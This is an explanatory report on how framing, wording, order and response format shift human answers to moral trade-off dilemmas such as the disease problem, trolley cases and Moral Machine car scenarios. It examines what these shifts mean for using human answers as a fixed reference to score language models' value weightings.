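# Framing, Wording and Order Effects in Human Value Trade-offs, and the Limits of a Human Reference for AI

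## How human answers become a reference for scoring AI

Psychologists, economists and, more recently, AI researchers ask people to weigh one value against another, such as one life against five, a child against a pensioner, or a pedestrian who obeys the lights against one who ignores them. Each answer is a trade-off judgement about how much of one value to give up for another. Researchers can use many such judgements to infer a value weighting, meaning the relative importance of values such as age, number of lives and respect for the law.

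Researchers now ask language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, the same kinds of questions and score each model by how closely its value weighting matches the human one. The human answers, or the weights computed from them, are the human reference. Researchers who score models this way treat the reference as fixed, but experiments going back to the late 1960s show that people often change their answers when the choice is reworded or reordered, or when they have to answer in another form. If these shifts are large, a model's score depends partly on how researchers happened to ask people the question.

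One data set widely used as a human reference comes from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories.

### Writing the questions and asking people

The first step in building a reference is choosing the cases. Awad and colleagues chose nine factors: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, lawful or unlawful pedestrians, high or low social status, fit or less fit, women or men, pedestrians or passengers, and staying on course or swerving. Software then drew dilemmas from about 26 million possible combinations.

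The builder must also choose the wording, the order and the response format, meaning the form an answer must take. Visitors to the Moral Machine saw two drawings and the question "What should the self-driving car do?", and could press a button to read a description. Each session had 13 dilemmas in varying order, and the software randomly chose which outcome appeared on the left. Visitors could answer only by clicking one of the two outcomes. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) attribute the apparent preference for treating lives unequally to this format. Together these decisions make up a frame, one way of describing and asking about a choice while the outcomes stay the same.

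The Moral Machine's sample was self-selected, and the visitors who filled in its survey were mostly male, college-educated and in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers against taking the results as the final word on what societies prefer.

A reference can also come from far fewer people and use a different format. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) compares models with 282 people who rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The "weights" here are the mean human ratings, which are 3.31 for statements about harming innocent people for a greater good and 3.65 for statements about making personal sacrifices to help strangers.

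The model then answers the same questions, or nearly the same. Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, had to turn the drawings into text because the models could not take pictures, and wrote fuller descriptions than the website's own. The prompt asked which case "is better for autonomous driving", whereas people had mostly judged pictures and answered what the car should do. These differences may not matter, but the comparison depends on that assumption. Marraffini and colleagues gave each model six versions of the instructions, some with the scale reversed, and averaged the answers because they were concerned about the effect of wording on the models. The human averages, however, come from the original questionnaire, which had a single set of instructions.

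### From choices to weights

Researchers use conjoint analysis, a technique from 1970s marketing research, to turn people's choices into weights. People choose between options that differ in several attributes at once, and the analyst works out how much each attribute contributed to the choices. The usual measure is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), the average change in the chance that people choose an option when one of its attributes changes. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto proposed it in 2014 in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*.

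If people spare the younger party in 75 per cent of cases and the older party in 25 per cent, the AMCE of age is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. A value of 0 means that age made no difference on average, and a value of 1 means that people always spared the young. When every case sets young against old and people must pick one, the two shares add up to 100 per cent, so the AMCE is twice the share sparing the young, minus one. The Moral Machine's figure for age is 0.49, which corresponds to sparing the younger party in roughly three cases out of four.

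Real cases differ in more than age, and the word "average" covers the rest. Hainmueller and colleagues explain the calculation with election candidates. Take a rich candidate with a given set of other traits, facing a given opponent, and find the probability that voters choose that candidate. Make the candidate poor, leave everything else alone, and take the difference between the two probabilities. Repeat this for every other combination of traits, then average the differences, weighting each by how common its combination is. For age in the car dilemmas this comes to

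AMCE = Σ w(c) × [P(spared if young, c) − P(spared if old, c)]

where c stands for a combination of all the other features of the case, and w(c) for that combination's share of the cases. Nobody can observe the same voter making the same choice with and without the change. Random assignment of the attributes gets round this, because differences between averages of the observed choices then give an unbiased estimate.

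The shares w(c) can change the AMCE substantially even when the people and their values stay the same. If the age effect is 0.60 when nobody has broken the law and 0.20 when the younger party is jaywalking, the AMCE is 0.40 with equal numbers of both kinds of case. It rises to 0.56 if the younger party is jaywalking in only one case in ten. Hainmueller and colleagues consider this both an advantage and a drawback, because the analyst can choose a realistic mix of cases but it is not always clear which mix to choose.

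An AMCE also gives little information about how opinions vary across people. A value of 0.50 could come from a population in which everyone spares the young three times out of four, or from one in which three quarters of people always spare the young and the rest always spare the old.

The estimate assumes that a person's answer to a case does not depend on the cases that came before it or on which option stands on the left. Awad and colleagues partly tested both assumptions by recomputing the weights for each position in the session and each side of the screen. They could not do the same for the wording of the question or the two-way choice, because every visitor got the same ones. The closest available check uses the written description, which visitors could open with a button. Weights were larger among people who had read it than among those who had seen only the drawings. Awad and colleagues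 take this as some reassurance that unclear drawings had not inflated the effects. The difference also hints that presentation changes the size of the weights, but the readers had chosen to read and may have differed from the others to begin with.

### The distance score

With nine weights for people and nine for a model, the last step is to measure the gap. Takemoto used the Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance extended to nine dimensions. If m₁ to m₉ are the model's AMCEs and h₁ to h₉ the human ones, the distance score is

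D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

A score of zero means a perfect match. Two models with different errors can get the same score. A model that misses the human age weight by 0.30 and matches the other eight weights exactly has D = 0.30, and so does a model that is off by 0.10 on all nine.

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) applies the same method to a wider set of models. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, applies it to 75 model configurations and finds that distances tend to shrink as models grow. All three studies take their human weights from the original Moral Machine data.

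Suppose that framing the question differently moves the human weights by a distance δ. By the triangle inequality, any model's score D then changes by at most δ, so two models can swap places only if their scores differ by less than 2δ. If only the human age weight moved, from 0.49 to 0.39, δ would be 0.10, and a lead of less than 0.20 could be reversed. Whether a fixed reference is good enough therefore depends on how large the shifts are and how fine a distinction somebody wants to draw between models.

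### Why a fixed reference needs two kinds of invariance

The human weights are independent of the frame only if two principles hold. One is description invariance, which means that redescribing the same options should not change a preference between them. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman treat two descriptions as equivalent if the person choosing would, on reflection, see them as descriptions of the same problem.

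Their illustration is a choice between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some respondents read how many patients out of 100 would be alive at each stage, and others read equivalent figures for how many would be dead. In the survival version, 18 per cent of respondents chose radiation, compared with 44 per cent in the mortality version. The wording affected experienced physicians at least as much as clinic patients.

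Slovic's 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*, pairs description invariance with procedure invariance, which applies to response formats and requires that the method of getting an answer not change the preference. Slovic recounts an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Participants chose between a bet with a high chance of a modest win and a bet with a low chance of a large one, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Of those who chose the safer bet, 87 per cent put a higher price on the riskier one. Choosing and pricing are both ways to find out which bet a person values more, but for these participants they gave opposite results.

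A fixed reference needs both description invariance and procedure invariance because it records answers under one wording and one response format, but the formula for D includes neither. If description invariance fails, some of a model's distance from people may come from the wording, and if procedure invariance fails, some may come from whether people answered by clicking or by rating. Slovic goes further, arguing that without both principles a person's preferences cannot be represented as maximising any single measure of value, and that people often construct a preference when asked for it. On that view, 0.49 describes how people answer the Moral Machine's question, and there may be no underlying age weight that is independent of framing.

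That conclusion may be too strong for scoring, because invariance is a condition on individuals, while the reference is a population average. If a rewording pushes some people towards favouring the young and an equal number towards favouring the old, the average and D stay the same.

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a change of frame. Researchers measure it either by showing each frame to different people (a between-subjects design), as in the lung cancer study, or by showing all the frames to the same people (a within-subjects design), as in the casino study. When answers are choices, the usual measure is the percentage-point shift, the difference between two percentages, which for radiation therapy is 44 − 18 = 26 points. When answers are ratings, researchers often report Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation of the answers. For example,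 if a rewording raised the average rating for harming innocent people from 3.31 to 3.92, with a standard deviation of 1.22, d would be 0.5.

### Disagreement, change over time and the frame

Human answers to a dilemma also vary for reasons unrelated to the frame, most obviously because people disagree. In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) therefore give each country its own reference, which they treat as descriptive and open to revision. On a scale from 0 for the weakest national preference among 117 countries to 1 for the strongest, the United States scores 0.68 for sparing the larger group and Japan scores 0.00, although people in Japan also favour the larger group on balance. They also change the frame, from whom a car should spare to whom a robot should assist first, and expect this to affect the ranking of countries less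 than the size of the weights. That is plausible, but their 57,600 new decisions all come from language models, so they cannot show whether the ranking based on human answers would stay the same.

Populations do not always differ much. The 282 raters behind the Greatest Good Benchmark answered in English, and Marraffini and colleagues compare them with 15,420 people in ten Latin American countries who answered the same scale in Spanish. The averages were 3.38 against 3.31 for harming innocent people and 3.88 against 3.65 for helping strangers. These gaps give a Cohen's d of about 0.06 and 0.19, using the English-language sample's standard deviations.

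A single person may also answer the same case differently next week. Response stability is how often a person gives their own most frequent answer when a case is repeated. It cannot be measured from the Moral Machine, because there were 26 million possible dilemmas and a visitor almost never saw the same one twice. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, identify change over time as a source of instability whenever human judgements serve as a reference.

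Kierans and colleagues also describe a model's task in tests like the Moral Machine as predicting P(j | q, π), the distribution of judgements j that a population π would produce for a question q. The spread of that distribution represents disagreement, and changes in π represent differences between countries. The frame is part of q, so a reference collected with one wording and one format holds q constant, and readers can easily quote the result as though it depended on π alone.

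The rest of this report focuses on framing. Disagreement between people and change over time help show how much a framing effect matters. A rewording that shifts answers by more than the difference between two countries is a greater concern than one that shifts them less than a week's delay does. They also make framing effects harder to measure, because a person who answers differently under a second frame might have done so anyway, and two groups given different frames might have disagreed under the same one. Random assignment and large samples deal with the difference between groups. To separate framing from a person's own inconsistency, an experiment has to repeat some questions word for word.

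## Gain and loss framing in choices about lives

### The disease problem

Researchers have most often tested description invariance with a choice between two public-health programmes. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease outbreak expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 students chose between programmes A and B, and another of 155 chose between C and D.

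| Frame | Programme | Description | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | A | 200 people will be saved | 72% |
| Gain | B | 1/3 chance that all 600 will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will | 28% |
| Loss | C | 400 people will die | 22% |
| Loss | D | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that all 600 will | 78% |

Gain and loss framing means describing the same outcomes as either lives saved or deaths. A and C both leave 200 people alive and 400 dead. B and D are the same gamble, which also leaves 200 people alive on average. A student who dislikes gambling with lives can choose A and C, and a student who is willing to gamble can choose B and D. Both patterns respect description invariance, but most students chose A in one group and D in the other, which fits neither pattern. The share choosing the sure option was 72 per cent when the outcomes were described as lives saved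 and 22 per cent when they were described as deaths.

Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal in several other groups, including university faculty and physicians. Different people saw each framing, so the results don't show how many individuals would switch their choice.

### Prospect theory's explanation

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, a model of risky choice they had published two years earlier. In this model, people first code each outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a neutral reference point. Someone who reads that 200 people will be saved takes 600 deaths as the reference point and sees a gain of 200 lives, while someone who reads that 400 people will die takes no deaths as the reference point and sees a loss of 400.

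People then attach a value v to each gain or loss. The value function is curved, so that each further life adds less than the one before, and it is steeper for losses than for gains, which is known as loss aversion. Finally, people multiply each value by a decision weight w(p), which depends on the probability p but need not equal it. A gamble with outcomes x and y, at probabilities p and q, is worth

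w(p) × v(x) + w(q) × v(y)

and people choose the option with the higher total.

A common form of the value function raises the number of lives to a power. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated the exponent at 0.88. With that exponent, and with decision weights equal to the stated probabilities, the gain frame gives

- sure option: 200^0.88 ≈ 106
- gamble: 1/3 × 600^0.88 ≈ 93

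and the loss frame gives

- sure option: −(400^0.88) ≈ −195
- gamble: −(2/3 × 600^0.88) ≈ −186

The sure option is better in the first pair. In the second pair the gamble looks less bad, which matches what most students chose.

The reversal comes from the curvature of the value function, not from loss aversion, which played no part in the calculation. Every outcome in the loss version is a loss or zero, so loss aversion multiplies the value of both options by the same number and cannot change their order. If losses count double, the sure loss becomes −390 and the gamble −371, so the gamble is still better by the same proportion. If the exponent is then set to 1, which removes the curvature, both options are worth 200 in the gain frame and −800 in the loss frame, and the person is indifferent in each.

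Decision weights can strengthen the preference for the gamble in the loss frame. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people underweight moderate and high probabilities. If people treat a two-thirds chance as 0.6, the gamble's value rises from −186 to −167, while the value of the sure loss stays at −195.

The model can be used to identify the better option, but not how many people will choose it. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, points out that, taken literally, it predicts that everybody will choose the sure option when outcomes are framed as gains and the risky option when they are framed as losses. About a quarter of the original respondents in each frame chose the other option. The size of the shift therefore has to be measured in experiments.

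### A clause that should not matter

Prospect theory also has trouble explaining the effect of a small change to the text. The gambles in the disease problem have two parts, such as a 1/3 chance that everyone will be saved and a 2/3 chance that nobody will. Under the theory, saving nobody has a value of zero, so deleting the second part should not change people's answers.

*Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 1,119 Chinese participants, repeating an earlier experiment by Kühberger and Carmen Tanner. The four scenarios concerned environmental problems, such as contaminated drinking water and a fish disease. With the full description, 44 per cent chose the gamble in the gain frame and 65 per cent in the loss frame. When the researchers deleted the part of the gamble's description about nobody being saved or nobody dying,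 the figures were 57 and 54 per cent, and the framing effect disappeared. When they kept that part and deleted the rest of the gamble's description, the figures were 31 and 76 per cent.

Zhou and colleagues think fuzzy-trace theory fits these results better. In this theory, people reduce each option to its gist and ignore the exact numbers if the gist is enough to decide. In the gain frame, the sure option means that some people will be saved, and the gamble means that some or none will be. The possibility that none will be saved makes the gamble less attractive. In the loss frame, the possibility that none will die makes it more attractive. Without any mention of "none", the two options have the same gist and people have little reason to prefer either.

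The sure options in the original problem are incomplete too. The description of Programme A gives the 200 survivors but omits the 400 deaths, while the description of the gamble gives both possible results. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, attribute part of the usual effect to such mismatches. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*, confirmed this in a larger replication with 1,697 people, but also found a framing effect among the 477 participants who chose between completely described options, so incomplete wording is only part of the cause. Kühberger doubts that any single theory explains all the results, citing a comparison of four models in which most people's choices fitted a mixture.

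An editor could cut one of these clauses to save space, which is a practical problem for anyone building a human reference. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, cuts of this kind either eliminated the framing effect, which had been about 21 points, or raised it to 46.

### How large the effect is across studies

The original 50-point shift is unusually large. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) is a meta-analysis of 146 published experiments on moral questions, reported in 109 articles, with 49,564 participants. The average effect in between-subjects designs was d = 0.50. For a two-way choice with answers near an even split, a standard conversion gives about 61 per cent choosing an option under one frame and 39 per cent under the other.

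Within-subjects designs, in which each person sees both frames, gave d = 0.67. Researchers calculate this figure by dividing by the spread of each person's changes between frames, whereas in between-subjects designs they divide by the spread of answers. The two figures are therefore on different scales, and comparing them does not show that seeing both frames makes people more inconsistent.

The published studies probably overstate the effect, because journals are more likely to publish experiments that show one. Small experiments give noisy results, which would scatter evenly around the average if all of them were published. But McDonald and colleagues found few small studies with small effects, and a suspicious line of results just at the usual threshold for statistical significance. They applied a correction called trim and fill, which estimates how many low results are missing, adds artificial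 ones that mirror the high results, and recalculates the average. It added 93 results, more than a quarter of the enlarged set, and the average fell to d = 0.22, or roughly 55 against 45 per cent.

This lower figure is an estimate of what the missing studies would have shown, and the correction assumes that they exist. Small studies could also have larger effects for other reasons, such as stronger wording. There is good evidence that 0.22 is too low for the disease problem itself. In the Many Labs project, 36 teams ran the same experiment and found an effect of d = 0.60. They pooled every result, significant or not, which rules out selective publication among them. Kühberger also reports that his 2018 meta-analysis with Alexander Steiger, which covered framing in general, used a different correction and found an effect of 0.52 with no sign of publication bias.

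The size of the framing effect is less settled for other moral questions. McDonald and colleagues found d = 0.55 for the unmodified disease problem and 0.46 for all other scenarios. But most of those others were the disease problem with different numbers or another catastrophe, and these modified versions gave practically the same effect as the original. By subtraction, only about 36 of the 243 results came from substantially different scenarios. By a rough calculation that weights every result equally, their average is near 0.3. The trim-and-fill estimate might be more accurate for these scenarios than for the disease problem, but nobody has run a Many Labs test on a broad set of moral scenarios to check.

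The effect also varies widely between experiments. McDonald and colleagues estimate that about 80 per cent of the variation between results is not due to sampling error, and that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.32. If the true effects are normally distributed around the average of 0.50, 95 per cent of them lie between −0.12 and 1.12. The frame would then make no difference or slightly reverse the usual pattern in some experiments, and have twice the average effect in others. Anyone building a human reference for AI therefore cannot assume that the average applies to their own scenario and wording.

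The choice of participants explains little of the variation in framing effects. The effects were similar for students and non-students, and almost identical online and in person. Kühberger also finds no consistent link between framing effects and thinking style, so recruiting more reflective respondents does little to reduce them.

### Across countries and during a pandemic

Most of this evidence comes from a few countries, but a survey from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic reached much further. Im and Chen (2022), in *To save or lose?*, analysed answers to a version of the disease problem from 102,830 people in 49 countries. They found the framing effect in every country. They measured it with Cohen's h, which compares two proportions p₁ and p₂:

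h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

The international figure was 0.612, equivalent to about 65 per cent choosing the sure option in one frame and 35 per cent in the other. The same formula gives about 1.05 for the original 72 and 22 per cent.

The size of the framing effect varied between countries. Im and Chen found that effects tended to be somewhat smaller in more collectivist societies, and that people there chose the sure option less often in both frames. Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, used the same survey with stricter exclusions, which left 88,181 people from 47 countries. They also found that the effect differed by country. Their overall effect was d = 0.69, larger than in Many Labs. People who worried more about the virus showed slightly larger effects.

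Both analyses draw on one survey, so they do not confirm each other independently. Volunteers found the survey through social media, and nearly three quarters of those whom Rachev and colleagues analysed were women. This sampling cannot easily explain why every country showed the effect, but it could easily have distorted the ranking of countries. The variation between countries complicates references that give each country its own weights. A change of frame would shift some countries' weights more than others, so applying the same correction to every country would not fix them.

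Rachev and colleagues also asked people whether they recognised the disease problem. The framing effect was roughly a fifth smaller among the 6,946 who said they did. The problem has appeared in popular books, so new samples may include more people who recognise it than the early ones did.

In a recent replication, *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, Gaines (2025) found almost no framing effect. In September and October 2020, 1,000 Americans imagined being in charge of pandemic policy for their state, where lifting all restrictions would cause 600 deaths a week. They chose between two options for a slower reopening. One was described as either saving 200 of those people or resulting in 400 deaths, and the other was the usual gamble. The gap between the gain and loss frames was about 5 points and not statistically significant.

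Gaines had expected that a real and pressing problem might make people think harder and so resist the frame, but the details do not support this well. Among the 134 respondents who knew somebody who had died of COVID-19, the gap was about 20 points, compared with 6 among those who did not, although the groups were too small for a firm conclusion. The wording is another possible reason. The gain version described saving "200 of those 600 people", which makes the 400 deaths easier to see and may discourage readers from taking "200" to mean "at least 200". But the answers differed most from the original in the loss frame, where Gaines had changed the wording less.

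Gaines compared this result with 11 others from experiments in 2020. None reached the original 50 points, but most were at least as large as the Many Labs effect, including some from experiments that mentioned COVID-19 by name. His result is best read as coming from the low end of a wide distribution. It also shows that a careful experiment with a seemingly similar vignette can fail to find an effect that appears in 49 countries.

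### Probabilities, numbers of lives and time pressure

DeKay and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerating Psychological Science With Metastudies*, tested which conditions change the framing effect by running a metastudy, a large set of tiny experiments that differ in many respects at once. As Kühberger describes it, they varied the number of lives from 60 to 6,000, replaced people with animals, crops or money, used 13 different probabilities, and changed the order and layout of the options. The framing effect averaged about 26 points and persisted across almost all of these changes.

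The result for the number of lives fits the calculation above. With 6,000 people at risk instead of 600, the sure option and the gamble both become about 7.6 times as valuable, so the ratio between them stays the same.

Probabilities make more difference. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) found that people avoid risk when gains are likely but seek it when gains are unlikely, as buyers of lottery tickets do, and that the pattern reverses for losses. They attribute this to people giving small probabilities too much weight. Suppose one programme saves 6 people for certain and another has a 1 per cent chance of saving 600. Using the paper's exponent of 0.88, the sure option is worth 6^0.88, or about 4.8. If people treat the 1 per cent chance as though it were 5 per cent, the gamble is worth about 14, so they should take it. The usual framing effect should then shrink or even reverse.

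DeKay and colleagues found smaller framing effects at extreme probabilities, such as 0.01 and 0.99, than in the middle of the range, and *Probabilities and the Risky-Choice Framing Effect* provides further evidence for this inverted-U pattern. Within the middle range, the differences are slight. In a second experiment, about children's health, Zhou and colleagues tried probabilities of 25, 47 and 72 per cent and found effects of 30, 27 and 19 points, a decline they could not distinguish from chance.

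In a third experiment, Zhou and colleagues varied the number of sick children so that the gamble would protect 8, 10 or 12 of them on average, while the sure option always protected 10. In the gain frame, 44 per cent chose the gamble when it would protect 8 on average, and 50 per cent when it would protect 12. In the loss frame, 70 per cent chose it in both cases. Switching from the gain frame to the loss frame therefore raised the share choosing the gamble by 20 to 26 points in those two conditions. An analyst who used these choices to infer how much people care about the number of children protected would find a weak preference, and a much stronger response to the wording.

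People's answers about lives can also change when the wording of gains and losses stays the same. In another question about an epidemic, most of Tversky and Kahneman's respondents in 1981 preferred an 80 per cent chance of losing 100 lives to a sure loss of 75. Yet they preferred a 10 per cent chance of losing 75 to an 8 per cent chance of losing 100. A third version gave a 10 per cent probability that the disease came from a dangerous virus, in which case the programmes would mean either a sure loss of 75 lives or an 80 per cent chance of losing 100. The overall chances were again 10 and 8 per cent, but people chose as they had in the first version. They apparently ignored the 90 per cent chance that nobody was at risk and reacted to the word "sure".

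The evidence on how time pressure changes the framing effect is mixed. With limits of one to three seconds, the effect seems to grow as the limit gets tighter. This fits a common assumption among researchers that hurried people rely on intuition and are therefore easier to sway, and Kühberger cites work in which making people deliberate reduced the effect. But limits of 35 or 40 seconds have also reduced it, perhaps because part of the effect develops while people think about the wording. A reference collected from people clicking quickly through a website may therefore differ from one collected in a slow interview, even with identical text.

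### Trade-offs with no gamble

The car dilemmas and rating scales now used as human references rarely involve a gamble. In the Moral Machine, each option specifies who lives and who dies. Prospect theory's explanation of the disease problem does not apply to such cases because it depends on comparing a certain outcome with a risky one.

Suppose that one programme is certain to save 400 of 600 people and another is certain to save 300. With the exponent of 0.88, these outcomes are worth 195 and 151 when described as lives saved, and −106 and −151 when described as 200 and 300 deaths. The first programme has the higher value in both frames, but curvature can still affect how much better it looks, since the value larger in magnitude is 1.29 times the other in the gain frame and 1.43 times in the loss frame. Framing might therefore shift how people rate the programmes without changing which one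 they choose.

Loss aversion does not explain the framing effect in the disease problem, but it can matter here. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of shops that charge more for paying by credit card. The card industry wanted shops to call the difference a discount for cash, because customers mind paying a surcharge more than missing a discount. The choice involves no risk, but the label determines which price customers treat as normal.

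A trade-off between two groups of people can work the same way. Imagine that a health service can pay for either a ward that saves 10 children a year or one that saves 15 adults, and that a respondent values all lives equally but counts losses double. With no starting point, the respondent chooses the adults. If the money already goes to the children's ward, switching means losing 10 lives and gaining 15, which comes to −20 + 15 = −5, so the respondent keeps the children's ward. An analyst would wrongly conclude from that answer that the respondent values one child above one and a half adults. Car dilemmas also have an obvious starting point, since the car will hit somebody if it stays on course.

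A positive or negative label can also change how people judge a single option. Kühberger gives the example of minced beef, which people judge differently when it is labelled "80 per cent lean" rather than "20 per cent fat". The usual explanation is that good words evoke good associations. He cites a meta-analysis of 25 food studies in which such labels had a large effect on attitudes (d = 0.82) and almost none on what people intended to do (d = 0.05). If labels affect moral judgements in the same way, which is far from certain, references built from ratings would be more exposed to this effect than those built from choices.

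There is little direct evidence on the size of the framing effect when neither option is a gamble. McDonald and colleagues wanted to test whether the effect depends on risk but could not, because most of their results came from versions of the disease problem with one sure and one risky option. The rough figure of 0.3 for other scenarios is the nearest substitute. In a choice between a younger and an older party, an effect of that size would lower the share sparing the younger from 75 per cent to about 64 per cent, and the AMCE for age from 0.50 to about 0.27. However, much of the effect may cancel out when both options describe deaths in the same words.

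## The words for the act and for the verdict

### Killing one or saving five

An experiment with the trolley problem shows that a wording effect can persist even when both options use the same words. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can throw a switch that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. The outcome of each choice is certain. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave half of their participants options worded in terms of death and the other half options worded in terms of rescue.

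| Wording | Stated result of throwing the switch | Stated result of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Kill | Death of the one person on the side track | Death of the five people |
| Save | Rescue of the five people on the main track | Rescue of the one person |

In *The Non-moral Basis of Cognitive Biases of Moral Intuitions* (Thomas, 2008), participants rated each option from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree), with no zero. On average, they leaned towards throwing the switch in the save wording (+0.65) and against it in the kill wording (−0.78). The shift of 1.43 points is about a seventh of the scale's length. If the answers had been spread evenly across the scale, the standard deviation would be about 3.4 and Cohen's d about 0.4, somewhat less than in the disease problem.

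Prospect theory does not predict this shift, because when outcomes are certain it favours saving more lives under either wording. The options probably shifted answers by emphasising different results. Everyone had already read that throwing the switch would save five people and kill one, but the kill wording paired the act with the one death and the save wording with the five survivors. Thomas argues that many framing effects on moral judgements arise this way, because a change of wording makes some facts more salient than others. If so, an option that states both results should produce a smaller effect.

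The effect is not dependable. Petrinovich and O'Neill report that wording strongly influenced answers in this study, but they summarize the effects of wording and order together as not always large and not always present.

Some researchers have since tried to keep the two words out of the question. In a dilemma set on an overloaded aircraft, the old question was whether to kill an injured person to save everyone else on board. *Moral judgment reloaded* (Christensen, Flexas and colleagues, 2014) instead asks about throwing one person out and keeping the rest in the air. This makes the wording more uniform across dilemmas, though "throw" is not a neutral word. *Judging the morality of utilitarian actions* raises a different objection, that the usual question covers only one of the two actions. Participants say whether it is appropriate to hit the switch to avoid five deaths, but not whether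 it is appropriate to leave it alone to avoid one.

In the Moral Machine's car dilemmas, a shift in people's willingness to act would mostly change one of the nine weights, the preference for staying on course over swerving. The software randomly varied which party stood in the car's path, so a general reluctance to swerve would count against the young about as often as for them, and its effects on the age weight would nearly cancel out. A questionnaire with nine fixed statements, like the one behind the Greatest Good Benchmark, has no such randomization to cancel the effects of a shift in willingness to act.

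### Wrong, inappropriate, forbidden or blameworthy

Researchers also use different words for the verdict, which makes their results harder to compare. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, tested how much the choice of word matters with 740 American adults. Each participant read 15 vignettes, including three trolley cases, and rated agreement with a statement such as "turning the train was wrong" from 1 to 9. The software randomly assigned each person one of four adjectives, with or without "morally" before it, and used that phrase throughout.

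Across all the vignettes, the average rating was 5.81 for "wrong", 5.80 for "inappropriate", 5.59 for "forbidden" and 5.45 for "blameworthy". The largest gap was 0.36 points, and the choice of adjective accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in answers. Adding "morally" lowered the average from 5.76 to 5.57, so people condemned the acts slightly less. Changing the order of the trolley cases moved their ratings by more than a point.

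The adjective's effect varied by kind of act, which these averages don't show. It made no detectable difference to ratings of the vignettes about deceit, about drunk driving with good or bad luck, or about a lost wallet and public sex, although the experiment was large enough to detect small effects. It mattered more for victimless offences such as consensual incest, which people rated 6.31 for "inappropriate" and 5.60 for "blameworthy". For disgusting ways of eating, the averages were 4.10 for "inappropriate" and 3.41 for "forbidden", and adding "morally" lowered ratings from 4.09 to 3.37.

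None of these shifts crossed the middle of the scale. People who called incest wrong also called it blameworthy, though less strongly, and O'Hara and colleagues conclude that researchers can legitimately compare studies that use different words. That seems right if the question is whether people condemn an act at all. Such comparisons are less safe for measuring how people weigh harm against purity, because changing the adjective shifts the ratings of impure acts but not those of several harmful ones.

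Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It's not right but it's permitted*, object that a small effect is not the same as no effect. They also suspect that seeing so many related vignettes revealed the experiment's purpose to participants. This concern is weaker for the adjectives, since each participant saw only one adjective and had no reason to think there were others.

### Should, would and permissible

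Changing the verdict word can change the question, and a difference in answers is then not a framing effect. If a person with settled views could answer two questions differently without contradicting themselves, the questions are about different things, and description invariance does not require the answers to match. Somebody may think diverting the trolley is permissible but not required, and so answer yes to "is it permissible?" and no to "should you?" The answer to "would you?" is a prediction about one's own behaviour, and a person can believe that diverting the trolley is right and still expect to freeze. Judgements of "wrong" and "blameworthy" can also differ. O'Hara and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Fiery Cushman in which people rated harmless acts as more wrong than blameworthy only when the agent had intended and expected harm.

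Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal compared six of these questions. They gave 660 people dilemmas in which a smaller wrong would prevent a larger harm. Participants rated whether the act was wrong, blameworthy, impermissible or unacceptable, whether the agent should do it, and whether it was the best action. The researchers scored all six questions on a 7-point scale, with higher numbers meaning stronger condemnation. The "should" and "best action" questions produced harsher scores than the other four.

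Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal suggest that these two questions draw attention to the calculating side of the act, and that participants answered harshly to avoid looking cold. A simpler explanation is that people who think the act is optional will disagree both that the agent should do it and that it is wrong. The first answer counts as condemnation and the second as approval. The result is also not very secure, because adding question wording to the statistical model did not improve it when the researchers analysed the data by dilemma instead of by participant.

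The same experiment varied whether the act was legal, illegal or of unstated legal status. Illegality made judgements harsher under every wording, but it explained more of the variation in ratings of "impermissible" (3.1 per cent) than in ratings of the other terms (1.5 to 1.8 per cent). People seem to take "impermissible" to be partly about rules. Asking what is permissible could therefore inflate the weight for obeying the law in any reference that includes one, as the Moral Machine's does.

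People do not always use these words logically. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal cite a 2015 trolley study by Natalie Gold and colleagues in which more participants thought the trolley should be diverted than thought diverting it was permissible. Anything a person ought to do must also be permissible, so at least as many participants should have judged the diversion permissible. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal also cite that study and another from 2013 as evidence that people's moral judgements differ from their willingness to act.

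In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) leaves Petrinovich and O'Neill's result out of her review because they asked "What do you do?" and she wanted evidence about what people believe to be right, rather than what they would choose. She also suspects that framing affects answers to general questions about choices more than answers to explicitly moral ones, though the studies she compares differed in their scenarios as well as their questions.

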